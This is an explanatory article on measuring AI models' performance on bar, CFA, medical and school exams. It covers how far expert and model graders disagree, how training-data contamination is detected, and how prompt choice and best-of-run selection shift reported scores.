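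The three examiners were trained by Thailand's Bar Council and had graded bar exams before. They also wrote the three questions and the official answers before anyone sat the exam, so no model could have seen them. Each question was worth 10 points, and 15 out of 30 is the usual pass mark.

| Test-taker | Total out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Best human candidate | 21 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 |
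| GPT-5.4 Pro | 16 |
| Average of the 8 models | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale | 12 |
| Average of the 42 human candidates | 12.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 11 |
| GLM-5 | 9 |
| Minimax M2.5 | 9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8 |

Akarajaradwong and colleagues write that two of the eight models passed, but the scores they report show that three did. That is a pass rate of 38%, almost the same as the human candidates' 36% (15 of 42). The best models scored much higher than the average candidate, but not higher than the best candidate.

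The models' marks were uneven. The first question depended on the difference between how partners divide the management of a business among themselves and what they owe to outsiders. Gemini got 9 out of 10 for it, GPT-5.4 Pro got 2, and two other models got 0. Because there are only three questions, misreading one issue can decide whether a model or a student passes.

These results show that blind marking by official examiners is practical, and that strong models can pass under it. They don't show what GPT-4 would have scored in 2023, because the exams, languages and models are all different.

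### How far trained examiners disagree

Official graders do not necessarily agree on a single correct mark either. Each Thai examiner had marked one question for all participants. Akarajaradwong and colleagues then chose five participants and had all three examiners mark all 15 of their answers, using the same official grading rules and model answers.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. For the three examiners it was 0.36, which is low. Almost all the disagreement came from three answers to one question. In each, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the code that decides the point. One examiner treated the omission as fatal and gave the answers 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The grading rules do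 not cover this situation, so both approaches are defensible. Without those three answers, alpha rises to 0.73.

The researchers deliberately did not have the examiners calibrate with one another beforehand, because they wanted to measure how much experts differ without calibration. The examiners had an official rubric and the right training, but one still gave an answer 1 out of 10 when another gave it 8. The result therefore strengthens Martínez's objection about calibration more than his objections about rubrics and training.

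Over all 15 answers, the strictest examiner averaged 4.7 out of 10 and the most generous 6.3. Scaled proportionally, that gap is about 33 points on the 200-point written half of the bar exam, more than the 28 points by which GPT-4 cleared the usual pass mark. Without the three disputed answers, the gap falls to about 15 points, which GPT-4 could have lost and still passed. The comparison is rough because it applies a gap between three Thai examiners to an American exam.

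When a strict grader marks every candidate in a state, everyone's marks are low, so the average is too, and scaling cancels out the strictness. GPT-4's essays had no such correction, so any strictness or generosity in its two graders directly affected the score.

### Can a model do the marking?

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use a language model to score answers, giving it the question, a reference answer and a rubric.

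Karp and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the official marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, and asked it to mark the three Polish judgments that the committee had failed.

| Model that wrote the judgment | Official committee | GPT-4o as grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4o would have passed all three papers with high marks. Its best and worst marks were only 5 points apart, compared with 29 for the committee. The two sets of marks were close on language, at least for GPT-4.1 and Claude, but far apart on substance. For use of legal provisions, the committee gave every model zero, while GPT-4o gave every model 28 out of 30. Three papers on one case are a very small sample, and GPT-4o was already an older model at the time, but missing invented statutes is a clear failure in a grader of legal exams.

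Akarajaradwong and colleagues got a more favorable result with newer models as graders. They had 26 models mark the same 15 Thai answers as the examiners, using the same materials. The three leading models they studied most closely had an alpha of 0.77, agreeing with one another much more than the examiners did. On the two questions where the examiners mostly agreed among themselves, the examiners and the three models were equally consistent, each group with an alpha of 0.75.

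On the three disputed answers, 22 of the 26 models gave average marks at or near those of the two generous examiners. Only the small GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, and on just two of the three answers. High agreement among several of these models can therefore hide a real dispute among experts, including the possibility that a qualified examiner would have failed the answer.

Some of the smaller models graded more oddly. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. GPT-5.4 Mini gave credit for a correct conclusion almost regardless of the reasoning behind it, although reasoning is most of what a law exam is meant to test.

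The largest test of model graders used school essays instead of professional exams. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 2,377 student essays, almost always at least three times each. He registered his hypotheses and methods before collecting any data, so he could not choose the analysis to suit the results. Of these essays, 977 were practice essays in Portuguese for Brazil's national high school exam, and 1,400 were in English.

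He mainly found that model graders differ in severity, or how harshly they mark overall. On the Brazilian exam's 1,000-point scale, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest 189 below them, a spread of 219 points on the same essays. Yet all 12 models had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures whether two graders put essays in a similar order, so it does not show whether one of them marks everything lower. Researchers often cite correlation as evidence that a model grader works, but it is the wrong evidence for a pass or fail decision.

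The human marks on the Brazilian essays came from online practice services and may not be very reliable. The English essays are a better test because two trained people marked each one. Their average marks differed by about 1% of the scale, while the model graders' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it, depending on the set of essays. This is partly because the marks of 11 models will naturally spread more than those of two people, but after Sunkavalli adjusted for this, the models still varied at least seven times as much.

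GPT-4o's marks were far too high in Poland, while 11 of these 12 models gave the Brazilian essays lower marks than the human markers did. So no standard correction works for model graders' scores. Even versions of the same model can differ, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave identical essays an average mark 133 points lower than version 4.5 did.

Averaging several marks for each essay makes the score steadier but no less biased. Calibrating against human marks helps more. Sunkavalli used 100 human-marked essays to estimate how harsh each model was and then adjusted its scores, which cut the typical error from 191 points to 160. At a trial pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays before the adjustment, judged by the human marks. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

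### The finance exam that a model marked

This matters for a set of results that look much stronger than GPT-4's. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on practice versions of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams, a three-level qualification for investment professionals. Levels I and II are entirely multiple choice and are scored with an answer key. Half of the Level III questions ask for written answers, all of which were marked by OpenAI's o4-mini with no human checking the marks.

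These are the scores when the researchers told the models to reason step by step:

| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written (marked by o4-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 64.4% | 48.3% | 52.3% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4 | 80.9% | 69.9% | 65.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o | 90.6% | 73.9% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91.3% | 85.8% | 81.8% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.8% | 89.8% | 74.2% | 79.0% |
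| Grok 4 | 95.9% | 86.4% | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5 | 96.7% | 92.6% | 75.0% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 92.6% | 86.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.0% | 92.0% | 80.3% | 92.0% |

The highest scores on the first two levels were 97.6% for Gemini 3.0 Pro on Level I (misprinted as Level II in the abstract) and 94.3% for GPT-5 on Level II, both without step-by-step reasoning. The newer models made almost no mistakes in quantitative methods. Ethics was their weakest subject, and even the best of them got 17% to 21% of the Level II ethics questions wrong.

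The first three rows repeat earlier work. In 2023, Callanan and colleagues found that ChatGPT failed Levels I and II and that GPT-4 did better. Patel and colleagues reran both models on newer practice exams and got almost the same results when they didn't ask for reasoning. GPT-4 scored 73.3% on Level I, compared with 73.2% earlier, and 55.7% on Level II, compared with 57.4%. ChatGPT scored 58.9% on Level I, compared with 58.8%. The multiple-choice baselines are therefore solid, and the rise from GPT-4 to the models of 2025 is real progress on this kind of question.

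The written baselines match much less closely. GPT-4o scored 46.2% on the written part of Level III in a 2024 evaluation by Mahfouz and colleagues, and 66.7% in the one by Patel and colleagues. ChatGPT's score rose from 17.4% to 44.4%. Patel and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's score changed because they used different practice exams and a later version of the model. But the same two models gained only about 5 and 8 points on Level III's multiple-choice questions. More generous marking would produce this pattern, but the published figures don't show whether that happened.

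Step-by-step reasoning made little difference to the newer models' multiple-choice scores, but it raised Gemini 3.0 Pro's written score from 86.6% to 92.0% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 73.4% to 79.0%. The reasoning may have improved the answers, but it also made them longer, and model graders tend to favor long answers, as Patel and colleagues point out. They call the written scores an approximation and say that qualified CFA charterholders should check them.

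Patel and colleagues count Level III as a pass if the average of the two parts is at least 63%, an unofficial estimate of the real pass mark. GPT-4 averaged 62.0%, so slightly more generous marking would have given it a pass. GPT-5 averaged 73.4% and would still pass if its written score fell from 71.8% to 51%. Gemini 3.0 Pro would pass with a written score of 46%, half the 92% that o4-mini gave it. In Poland, the marks GPT-4o gave were too high by at least 51 points, an error large enough to overturn every Level III pass in the table. Such a large error is less likely here, because o4-mini had a rubric that assigns points to specific parts of a short answer, while the Polish candidates had to write an entire judgment. The newest models probably did pass Level III, but their written scores came from o4-mini, and nobody yet knows what an examiner would have given them.

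## Had the models already seen the questions?

A multiple-choice exam with an answer key needs no graders, but a model can still score well because its training data contained the questions. Showing that this happened requires evidence both that the questions were in the training data and that they raised the score. A model may gain nothing from a question in its training data, because it retained nothing useful or would have answered correctly anyway. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers distinguished "memorization", or storing test questions, from "exploitation", or using them to score higher. Exploitation increased with the size of the model and with the number of times the questions appeared in its training data.

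### How OpenAI searched its training data

OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 had seen a minority of its exam questions in training. It checked each exam in five steps:

1. Remove all spaces and symbols from the questions and the training data, leaving only letters and numbers.
2. Pick three strings of 50 characters at random from each question, or use the whole question if it is shorter than that.
3. Flag the question if any of the three strings appears in the training data.
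4. Remove the flagged questions and work out the score again from the rest.
5. Report the lower of the two scores.

OpenAI's search for exam questions in GPT-4's training data ignored the answers and, for some exams, the answer options. It also left out the data from the second round of training, which OpenAI thought was unlikely to contain any particular question because there was so little of it.

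| Exam or section | Questions flagged | Marks earned on unflagged questions | Marks earned on flagged questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 0% | 74.5% | none flagged |
| LSAT | 39% | 83.6% | 64.1% |
| GRE, quantitative | 35% | 88.5% | 71.4% |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program (practice questions for doctors) | 19% | 75.1% | 73.0% |
| AP English Literature, multiple choice | 82% | 60.0% | 75.6% |

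OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect overall, because removing the flagged questions raised scores about as often as it lowered them.

On the LSAT, GPT-4 did worse on the questions flagged as possibly seen in training, answering 25 of 39 correctly, compared with 51 of the 61 unflagged questions. Removing the flagged questions raised its estimated score from 163 to 169, and OpenAI reported the lower score.

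The flagged questions may simply have been harder than the unflagged ones, as The Kaitchup's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* points out, so this doesn't show that exposure made GPT-4 worse. A match can also come from a passage printed with the question, which the model may have seen without seeing the question itself. The search flagged 45 of the 55 multiple-choice questions in AP English Literature, probably because that exam quotes published literature.

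To measure the effect of exposure, OpenAI would have needed to know how GPT-4 would have done on the same 39 LSAT questions without having seen them. Exposure added five or six correct answers if GPT-4 would otherwise have got half of them right, and none if it would have got 64% right. The published figures fit both possibilities. Reporting the lower score, 163, is therefore less cautious than it sounds, because that score still includes all 39 flagged questions.

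A separate problem is that the 169 is hard to compare with human scores. As The Kaitchup observes, nobody has ever taken an LSAT with 39% of the questions missing. OpenAI put 169 at about the 97th percentile, but that percentile is based on people who took the whole exam. If the missing questions were the hardest, those people would also have done better without them.

*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* found the opposite pattern. It estimated that about 25% of its medical questions had been in the training data of MedGemma-27B, and about 12% in that of Llama-3.3-70B. On 200 questions that appeared clean, both models chose the right answer noticeably less often, but the quality of their reasoning barely changed. Exposure to the questions may have helped the models pick answers but not explain them. Again, though, the clean questions may just have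 been harder.

### A copy that the search would miss

Suppose an exam includes this invented question:

> On May 3, Alvarez agreed in writing to sell Baker 40 used pianos for 900 dollars each. On June 9, Baker refused delivery, and Alvarez resold the 40 pianos for 700 dollars each. How much can Alvarez recover?

A study website in the training data has this version, with a worked solution:

> On July 8, Connor agreed in writing to sell Dalton 25 used pianos for 600 dollars each. On August 2, Dalton refused delivery, and Connor resold the 25 pianos for 450 dollars each. How much can Connor recover?

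With spaces and symbols removed, the longest string the two versions share is 22 characters. Every 50-character string from the exam question therefore contains at least one name or number that differs on the website, so the search finds no match. The solution is still the same, because in both versions the seller recovers the difference between the two prices, ignoring minor costs. That is 40 × 200 = 8,000 dollars in the exam and 25 × 150 = 3,750 dollars on the website.

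The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised this objection in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* and called OpenAI's method "superficial and sloppy". OpenAI itself said that small differences in wording could cause the search to miss a match.

Training on reworded copies of test questions can raise a model's score greatly. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 13B, a small open model, on reworded test questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice set covering 57 subjects, including law and medicine. Its score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, close to the 86.4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. A search for matching strings did not detect the reworded questions. Training instead on Chinese translations of the questions and options raised the score to 80.9%.

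So a model can gain a great deal from questions that a string search cannot find. But Yang and colleagues trained the model on the reworded test 16 times, which is much more concentrated exposure than a few stray copies in a huge body of web text. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 gained in the same way.

Some developers now use a language model to look for training examples that resemble test questions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the paper on Nvidia's latest open models, describes a model grader that compares a training example with a test question and checks for two kinds of leakage. In "answer leakage", solving the training example gives the answer to the test question. In "method leakage", the same method solves both, and only surface details or numbers differ. The piano questions are an example of method leakage. It is debatable whether method leakage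 should count against a model, since law students also prepare for the bar by working through similar questions.

### Codeforces problems before and after September 2021

The clearest evidence that exposure raised one of GPT-4's scores comes from Codeforces, a coding contest website whose problems are dated. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. AI Snake Oil reports a test by the engineer Horace He in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If the date made no difference, the chance that all ten solved problems would be the older ones is about 1 in 185,000.

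Narayanan and Kapoor then tried problems from different parts of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before September 5 but none from after September 12. Easy problems are unlikely to have become that much harder within a week. When they gave GPT-4 only a problem's title, it also produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, though it had no internet access.

The link shows that GPT-4 had seen the problem, and the sudden drop suggests that having seen such problems raised its score. OpenAI's published Codeforces rating of 392, which was below the 5th percentile, was unaffected because the company had tested GPT-4 on recent problems. Narayanan and Kapoor could not repeat the test for exams outside programming because they knew of no clean way to separate old questions from new ones.

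### Was the bar exam an exception?

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a footnote that every exam OpenAI used was public except the bar exam. They had few details about it, but inferred from the involvement of Casetext and CodeX that it was new.

The essays and practical tasks came from the July 2022 exam, after GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen them in training. ABA Journal reported that GPT-4 took all sections of that exam, but the multiple-choice questions that Katz and colleagues used came from a practice exam made up of older official questions. GPT-4 could have seen those questions in training, and it did better on them than on the written half.

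The main evidence that the models had not seen the multiple-choice half of the bar exam is that OpenAI searched its training data and found no matches. But OpenAI's table lists the exam's 400 points as its number of questions, so it is unclear exactly what OpenAI searched for.

The Kaitchup objects that a long bar question may contain about 1,500 strings of 50 characters, and OpenAI checked only three. If a tenth of those strings were in the training data, three random picks would miss them 73% of the time (0.9³). With ten such questions, the chance of missing all ten falls to about 4% (0.9³⁰). The search could therefore miss every partly copied question if there were only a few, but it would probably catch at least one if there were many. Reworded copies are a more serious concern, because checking more strings would miss them too.

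How many questions would GPT-4 have had to memorize for contamination to explain its pass? With 140 points from the written half, it needed 133 from the multiple-choice half in the strictest state, or about 60% of the questions correct. It got 75.7%. Suppose it answered every question it had seen correctly and would have got 60% of the others:

share seen + 0.60 × (1 − share seen) = 0.757

The model would then have seen about 39% of the questions, or nearly 80 of the 200. OpenAI's search could not plausibly have missed that many exact copies, so nearly all of them would have to be altered versions. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain the pass.

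GPT-4's rank is again more fragile. By Martínez's conversions, ten fewer correct answers would lower its score by about eight points, moving it from about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates to about the 53rd. No published evidence shows that GPT-4 got ten answers right because it had already seen the questions, but the search was not sensitive enough to rule that out.

### What other methods can show

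Researchers outside a company usually cannot search its training data, so they look for indirect signs of exposure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable method of detection. Each method has a different weakness:

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Compare questions from before and after the end of training | That scores are higher on older questions | Whether the newer questions are harder |
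| Give half a question and ask for the rest | That the model has memorized the text | Whether this raised its score |
| Hide a wrong answer option and ask for it | That the model probably saw the question | Whether it guessed the option from the others |
| Reword the questions | That the score depends on the wording | Whether the model had seen the original |
| Use questions behind a paywall | That exposure is less likely | Whether buyers copied them elsewhere |
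| Use an exam written after training | That the model did not see that exam | Whether it saw similar, older questions |

### When a comparison by date finds nothing

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) show in *Test of Time* why steady scores on questions published after training ended do not prove that an exam is clean, although the Codeforces result might suggest that they do.

Researchers collected physics and mathematics papers published over 26 months and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 1,643 questions based on them. Eight models did about two percentage points better on questions from papers published after their training data ended than on questions from earlier papers.

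Zhang and colleagues then took sentences directly from the abstracts of research papers and blanked out important words. On one set of these questions, three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower when the papers were newer than their training data. On another set, the drop was only 0.7 to 2.3 points, so the wording of the questions affected the size of the drop.

The same thing happened with LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems labelled by publication date. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done clearly worse on problems published after their training ended, but there was no longer a clear drop when o4-mini reworded the problems without changing the solutions.

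A sharp drop is therefore useful evidence, especially if it is as sudden as the one on Codeforces, but the lack of a drop is weak evidence that the model hadn't seen the material. Zhang and colleagues tested this directly with OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. They chose a small sample of 40 papers that they knew were in that data, and used a technique that estimates which training documents most influenced an answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of questions that a model had written from the same papers.

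These results seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, whose model gained a lot from training on reworded questions. The amount of exposure may explain the difference. A model trained on a test 16 times can learn its answers in any wording, while a model whose training data included an exam paper among billions of other documents may benefit only if the wording is nearly the same.

### Asking a model to reproduce the exam

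In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), Nori, King and colleagues from Microsoft and OpenAI looked for memorized text in GPT-4's medical results. They report that the model answered about 87% of official USMLE practice questions correctly when the prompt included five worked examples.

The researchers tested for memorization with a method called MELD. They split each question in half, gave GPT-4 the first half at a temperature of zero, and had it write the same amount of text as the second half. They then counted the character changes needed to turn GPT-4's version into the real one, and treated it as a near-exact match if fewer than 5% of the characters differed.

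GPT-4 reproduced 17% of the questions in SQuAD 2.0, a public set of reading questions, with 99% overlap. It did not reach 50% overlap on any question in the USMLE materials.

The SQuAD result shows that MELD can detect memorization in GPT-4. But Nori and colleagues say only that MELD rarely gives false positives, and that they don't know how much memorization it misses. A model could remember that a certain set of symptoms goes with option C and still be unable to recite the question. The MELD results therefore make it unlikely that GPT-4 had memorized the USMLE questions word for word, but they don't rule out that it had seen them.

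A second approach tests whether models can reproduce the exact wording of a wrong option, which even someone who knows the right answer would have no obvious way to guess. In *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) hid one wrong option in each question and asked models to fill it in. On MMLU, GPT-4 produced the exact missing option 57% of the time and ChatGPT 52%.

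Some options are easy to guess, however. Yang and colleagues reproduce an MMLU question that asks whether two statements are true, with the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". Anyone who sees three of them can fill in the fourth. Researchers have to remove questions like this before an exact match is good evidence that the model had seen the question, and even then a match does not show how many points the model gained from having seen it.

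### Rewording MMLU in 2026

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried to measure the effect on scores. They took about 100 MMLU questions from six subjects and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each. One was a plain paraphrase. The other replaced names with indirect descriptions, such as an event associated with a person. The correct answer was supposed to stay the same.

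| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Indirect wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 points with indirect wording and 5.1 with a plain paraphrase. On law questions, indirect wording lowered accuracy by 19.8 points, from 63.5% to 43.7%. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that much of the models' performance on MMLU law questions comes from familiarity with particular phrasings.

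That conclusion is too strong for this experiment. There were only about 17 law questions, so a fall of 19.8 points is about three questions per model on average. Indirect wording also makes the reader work out who or what a description refers to, so the plain paraphrase is the fairer test. Nobody checked whether human test-takers also lost points on the new versions. GPT-4o wrote all of them, and its own score did not fall on either kind, which may be because it worded the questions in a way that suited it.

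The figures are also inconsistent, because the average fall with indirect wording is 7.0 points by model but 11.5 by subject. The two averages should be nearly equal, since each subject had about the same number of questions, and Reddy M and Karmakar do not explain the difference.

They also searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found 13.8% of them, with the answer, in the search results. They estimated that contamination adds 3.0 to 5.4 points to a model's accuracy, depending on the field, by multiplying accuracy by the share of questions found and then by a fixed 0.4. They assumed that exposure helps and did not measure whether it did.

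Finally, they repeated the hidden-option test and added one in which the model fills in a missing word. They report signs of memorization in 72.5% of questions, but that includes partial matches and single words, which language models are very good at guessing from context. Exact matches for the hidden option, which are stronger evidence, averaged 14.2%. GPT-4o's rate was 15.6%, far below the 57% that Deng and colleagues found for GPT-4.

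The study gives good reason to suspect that some MMLU scores depend on how the questions are worded, but it does not reliably measure how much. Rewording a question also leaves its answer options unchanged, whereas later tests of medical questions changed the options too.

### Paywalled and newly written exams

Nori and colleagues' second reason for doubting that GPT-4 had seen the USMLE questions was that the materials were behind a paywall, but this was true of only one of their two question sets. They bought 2,173 self-assessment questions but downloaded the other 376, a sample exam, from public files on the USMLE website.

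GPT-4 scored 86.65% on the paid questions and 86.70% on the free ones, so there is no sign that it did better on the free questions, which were easier to find. This comparison is rough because the two sets may differ in difficulty. GPT-3.5 did about five points better on the free questions.

*Collaborative intelligence in AI* argues that GPT-4 could not have seen the sample exam because the exam was released in June 2022. However, Nori and colleagues list web addresses for apparently the same files that include the date October 2021. Both dates are after GPT-4's training cutoff of September 2021, but October is only a month after it. Some of the questions may also have appeared in an earlier edition of the exam, so the files' release date does not show when the questions were first available.

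Paywalls have a similar weakness, because people who pay for questions can discuss them in public. Patel and colleagues tested models on recent, paywalled CFA practice exams but acknowledge that paraphrased versions of the questions may have reached the training data.

Models are less likely to have seen an exam written after their training ended, such as the Thai mock bar exam that Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe. Researchers compared Japan's 2019 and 2025 national medical exams because the health ministry released the 2025 questions after the training cutoffs of all four tested models, as *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* explains.

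A new question can still be answerable from older information. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that models could judge some newly published factual claims from information available before their training ended. This is a flaw in a test of whether a model can check new facts, but mostly not in a licensing exam, because a new question about settled law or a well-known disease is supposed to test existing knowledge.

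Recent models do extremely well on both old and new medical exams. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* covers 24 exams and tests models whose training data ended between June 2024 and August 2025. On questions without images, GPT-5.4 scored between 96.5% and 100% on every exam, Claude Opus 4.6 between 96.9% and 100%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 98.1% and 100%. With scores this high, a small benefit from having seen the questions in training would be hard to detect.

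The Vietnamese high school graduation exam is not a professional exam, but it allows a comparison with human candidates because the education ministry publishes the questions, answer keys and distribution of candidates' marks. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, tested eight models on 21 exam papers from 2025 and 2026. The 2025 papers had been public for more than a year, so the models may have trained on them. The ministry released the 2026 papers on June 19, 2026.

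Comparing the models' raw scores from the two years would be misleading, because seven of the eleven subjects became harder. In economics and law, a score of 6 out of 10 beat only 8% of candidates in 2025 but 74% in 2026. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tested whether the models' 2026 scores were lower than the change in the candidates' scores would predict. Across the ten subjects they could compare, they found no statistically significant evidence that they were.

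They call this a null result, not proof that the models were uncontaminated. Two other findings in their study weaken it further. Their adjustment assumes that exam papers that are harder for students are also harder for models, but students' average marks and the models' marks were not significantly correlated across 18 papers. The best models also had almost no room to benefit from exposure to the questions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each earned 97% of the available marks, with full marks on eight of the 18 papers.

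## How much did the choice of prompt move the score?

A model's exam score depends partly on how researchers ask the questions, even if the model has never seen the exam. If they try many prompts and settings and publish only the best result, readers will overestimate how well the model usually does.

The first headline bar exam score came from the best of several prompts. In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz tried seven types of prompt on GPT-3.5. Some asked for a single answer and others for a best answer and a backup, with or without an explanation. The pair also varied the temperature and other settings, and ran 107 practice exams in total. The most successful prompt asked the model to rank its top three choices, and with the best settings the model scored 50.3%.

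Choosing the best prompt probably raised the score much more than choosing the best settings. Bommarito and Katz ran 41 of the exams with the winning prompt, and those runs average 50.0%, so the choice of settings added only about 0.3 points to the headline score of 50.3%. Katz and colleagues later explained that the headline score was the result for the best prompt and settings, and that the averages in the earlier paper's tables were 42% to 46%. The tables printed in that paper don't contain this range because they cover only the winning prompt, so it may come from the supplementary results the team posted online. If the range is right, the headline score was about four to eight points above GPT-3.5's typical score.

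Bommarito and Katz did not hide this, and their abstract gives the figure as the result for the best prompt.

Some of the same researchers found a similar spread on accounting questions. *GPT as Knowledge Worker* (2023) describes a test of GPT-3.5 on 208 multiple-choice questions modeled on the US licensing exam for certified public accountants (CPAs). Ten prompts had average scores between 51.1% and 56.9%. The worst single run scored 50.0% and the best 57.6%.

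For GPT-4's bar exam, Katz and colleagues reported an average instead. They used two prompts at three temperatures, ran each combination three times, and got 75.7% across all the runs. GPT-3.5 scored 45.1% when averaged the same way on the same exam, but its headline score of 50.3% came from its best prompt. Comparing the two headline scores therefore understates the gain as 25 points, when the averages differ by almost 31.

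### Fifty more runs of GPT-4

Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test with two prompts. As in the original, both told GPT-4 to answer as if it were taking the bar exam and to rank its top three choices. One also asked for an explanation with a legal citation. He added two temperatures to the original three and ran each of the ten combinations of prompt and temperature five times, for a total of 50 runs.

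| Temperature | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.1% | 75.7% |
| 0.25 | 75.5% | 75.1% |
| 0.5 | 76.6% | 75.3% |
| 0.7 | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 75.2% | 75.0% |

The 50 runs averaged 75.6%, compared with the original 75.7%. The best and worst combinations were only 1.6 points apart, or about three questions out of 200. Martínez found no significant effect of temperature or of asking for an explanation.

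This is a very close replication, and it rules out the possibility that Katz and colleagues had lucky runs. But as Martínez recognized, the two prompts were very similar, so the test could not show how GPT-4 would respond to a quite different one.

### A bare prompt and a tailored one

Martínez therefore ran a second experiment with two new prompts. The bare prompt contained only the sentence "Please answer the following question", the question and its options. It did not mention the bar exam or specify an answer format. The tailored prompt used the best combination from the first experiment and added several sample bar questions with answers and explanations, which made it a few-shot prompt. He ran each prompt five times at a temperature of 0.5.

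| Prompt | Correct | Scaled score | Percentile, July candidates | Percentile, first-time candidates | Percentile, candidates who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 70.9% | about 150 | 70th | 64th | 48th |
| Original | 75.7% | about 158 | 86th | 79th | 69th |
| Tailored, with worked examples | 79.5% | about 164 | 95th | 87th | 82nd |

The tailored prompt scored 8.6 points higher than the bare one, a highly significant difference of about 17 correct answers. Martínez changed several things at once, so his results don't show how much each contributed. The worked examples probably account for three or four points, since the same prompt without them scored 76.6% and the 50 runs averaged 75.6%. The rest would then come from the instructions and formatting that the bare prompt lacked.

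Among first-time candidates, changing the prompt moved GPT-4 by 23 percentile points on the multiple-choice half. A percentile is therefore hard to interpret unless the report gives both the prompt and the comparison group. The difference is smaller on the whole exam. If the written score stays at 140, the bare prompt gives a total of 290 and the tailored one 304, at about the 53rd and 68th percentiles of first-time candidates. Both totals pass in every state, but neither is close to the 90th percentile.

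Martínez's tailored prompt also shows that GPT-4 could score higher on these questions than OpenAI announced. The announcement exaggerated GPT-4's rank because of the comparison group, not the prompt.

### How much luck can add

A better prompt can raise a model's score, but so can trying many prompts that are equally good and keeping the luckiest result. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly. The standard error, which measures how far a single run's score typically is from 75%, is

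√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200) = 0.031, or 3.1 points

If a team runs ten such exams and each run is independent of the others, the best one will on average be about 1.54 standard errors above the true level:

1.54 × 3.1 = 4.7 points

So the team would report nearly 80% for a model whose true level is 75%. That is almost exactly what Martínez's tailored prompt scored, though in this example no prompt is better than any other. The overestimate grows with the number of runs, averaging 1.7 points for the best of two and nearly 7 points for the best of fifty.

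Real runs of one model vary much less than this. The calculation treats every answer as an independent random draw, but whether a model gets a question about a rule of evidence right depends largely on whether it has learned the rule correctly, so the result is usually the same in every run. At a temperature of zero, repeating the exam gives almost no new information.

Suppose instead that the model always answers 140 of the questions correctly, always misses 40, and has an even chance of getting each of the other 20 right. Its average is still 75%, but only the 20 uncertain questions can change from run to run. A single run is typically only 1.1 points from the average, and the best of ten runs is about 1.7 points above it.

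This invented split fits Martínez's results well. Each figure in his first table is an average of five runs. If every answer were independent, the gap between the highest and lowest of ten such averages would typically be about 4.2 points. With 20 uncertain questions, it would be about 1.5 points. The actual gap was 1.6 points.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several similar prompts would therefore have added little to GPT-4's score on this exam. The choice can inflate a score more when the prompts differ more, because more answers change, and when the exam is short. On a 50-question test, the standard error in the independent case is 6.1 points, twice that on a 200-question test.

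Martínez gives a 95% confidence interval of 74.7% to 76.4% for his 50 runs, but they all used the same 200 questions, so the interval doesn't account for the choice of questions. GPT-4's score could easily fall outside that range on another exam, which would expose different gaps in its knowledge.

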